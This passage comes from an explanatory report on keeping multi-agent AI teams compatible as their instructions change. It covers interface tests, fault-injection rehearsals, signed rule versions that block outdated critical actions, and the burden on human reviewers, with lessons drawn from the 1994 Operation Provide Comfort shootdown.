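| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 |

The gain from 16% to 26% could be chance, but the gain from taking turns is much too large for that. It also appeared with all six combinations of other models and software that the researchers tried. Together, the two studies suggest that a team should finish its change and then hold it steady while the dependent teams adjust. This means teams have to wait, and Mediratta and colleagues consider taking turns impractical for hundreds of agents.

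More information can even do harm. When the second agent could see the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote the earlier work in 30% of handoffs, compared with 15% when it couldn't. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the other agent's edits for failed attempts at their own task. So a notice should probably explain both what the change is and why the other team needs it.

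### Tests at the interfaces

By the applied stage the teams' practices already differ and nobody knows it, so the remedy has to bring them into contact before an emergency does. The simplest method is an automatic check on whatever passes between teams. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request is a form with a field for the departure airport, the booking agent can see that the field is empty and ask.

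*SkillOps* builds such checks into each skill, which it describes as s = (P, O, A, V, F). P is what must be true before an agent uses the skill, O is the operation, A is the output, V is a test of the output, and F lists known ways to fail. *SkillOps* calls a missing V a validation gap. *AECP* (2026) checks an agent's finished code against the commitments that agent made to others, because broken commitments were a common cause of failure in *CooperBench*.

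Checks on one team's work can miss a mismatch with another's. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each of the two agents the official tests for its own request, joint success rose only to 38%, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that 70 of 72 skills for handling digits would have passed a test on their own, but that every pair interfered when the model had to use both in one call. Those skills were trained into the model, so the result may not carry over to written instructions.

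An interface test should therefore run both teams' current instructions together and judge the outcome, not the format. For the online shop, the test could install a version with a known fault and measure how long the fault lasts. Checking that the message contains "complete" would not reveal any problem. The receiving agents should also reject a faulty message instead of guessing what it means, because guessing hides the fault, as tolerance of faulty messages did with internet protocols.

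The number of tests grows quickly with the number of teams. Ten teams form 45 pairs, and 50 teams form 1,225. Xia and colleagues point out that some failures may occur only when three changes are combined, and 50 teams form 19,600 groups of three. A good list of dependencies would rule out most of these combinations, but tests based on that list would miss any dependency that nobody recorded.

### Rehearsal of the rare day

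Tests on ordinary tasks don't show what happens when coupling tightens. Engineers handle this with fault injection, deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. Netflix popularized the practice with software that caused failures in its running systems, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents. A tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay the handoff from a planning agent to a coding agent and log the delay so that researchers can trace its effects.

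Agents can rehearse far more often than aircrews can. To be 95% confident that a joint procedure fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 rehearsals in a row without a failure, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. If two teams depend on each other on only 1 day in 100, their ordinary work would take about 82 years to test the procedure that many times, but agents could run all the rehearsals overnight in a copy of the system.

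The result holds only for the instructions the agents used. If either team revises them, the company has to rerun at least some of the rehearsals. The copy must also resemble the real system, unlike the AWACS crew's simulator tape, which did not list Black Hawks as friendly. Good evidence shows that fault injection finds weaknesses in software, but the work on agents so far describes methods and benchmarks. It does not show that regular rehearsal keeps teams compatible while they keep adapting.

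### A signal that restores the common procedure

The last opportunity comes when the teams' work becomes more tightly coupled. Teams could use their own shortcuts on ordinary days and return to the common procedure at a set signal. In the shop example, the signal might be any attempt to install a fix in more than one region on the same day. Software would then load the written procedure for both teams and block the other 11 regions until the deployment agents had watched the first for 15 minutes.

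Li and colleagues have proposed something close to this. In their design, each safety rule has a version, a scope and an expiry date, and software keeps a signed fingerprint of the rules currently in force. Before taking a critical action, an agent must submit the fingerprint of the rules it worked from. If that fingerprint is out of date, the software blocks the action. An agent could still hold an outdated belief about another team's rules, but it could not take an irreversible step based on that belief.

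Li and colleagues prove that this works if every critical action goes through the check and the checks express the rules correctly, which are large assumptions. Somebody also has to decide which actions are critical, and the design cannot detect when coupling has tightened. The closest experimental support is the result on taking turns, because a signal could switch teams from working at the same time to working one after the other.

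A false alarm can prolong an outage. If the fix in the shop example is good, the full watch delays it by 10 minutes in each of 11 regions, which adds 110 region-minutes of unnecessary outage. After a few such delays, managers might turn the signal off. The common procedure may also have stopped working during months of disuse, so the teams need to rehearse switching to it.

In the 1994 operation, the rule that pilots report unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element served as a kind of signal, but Wickson and May did not follow it. A software lock would have been harder to ignore, though in a fighter it could also have stopped a pilot from defending himself. Most agent teams can wait a few minutes, but a team responding to a cyberattack may not be able to.

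### Where agents are better placed, and where they are not

Agents' clearest advantage over people is their records. Nobody could later explain the change to the Mode I rule, but a version history would at least have shown who made it and when. Agents' records are less complete than they look, however, because each agent's log covers only its own part of the work. Reid and colleagues recommend recording what an agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself, because misunderstandings often start with the inference.

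An agent can also read a new procedure at the start of its next task, whereas the Air Force took six months to recertify its AWACS crews. However, Gao and colleagues found missed updates, so instant distribution is not automatic.

The same speed makes agents harder for people to supervise. Suppose a company has 50 teams that each revise their instructions every three days, roughly the pace that Wang and colleagues found among edited skill files, and that 10 other teams depend on each one. That makes about 17 revisions a day and 167 pairs of teams to check. At half an hour a pair, checking them would take more than 80 hours a day, or over 10 full-time reviewers. Tired reviewers start to approve everything, so Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

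Operation Provide Comfort had six important interfaces between the helicopters and the fighters, which changed over months or years. A company with hundreds of interfaces that change every few days would have to leave most comparisons to automatic tests. People could then concentrate on changes that fail those tests and on irreversible actions.
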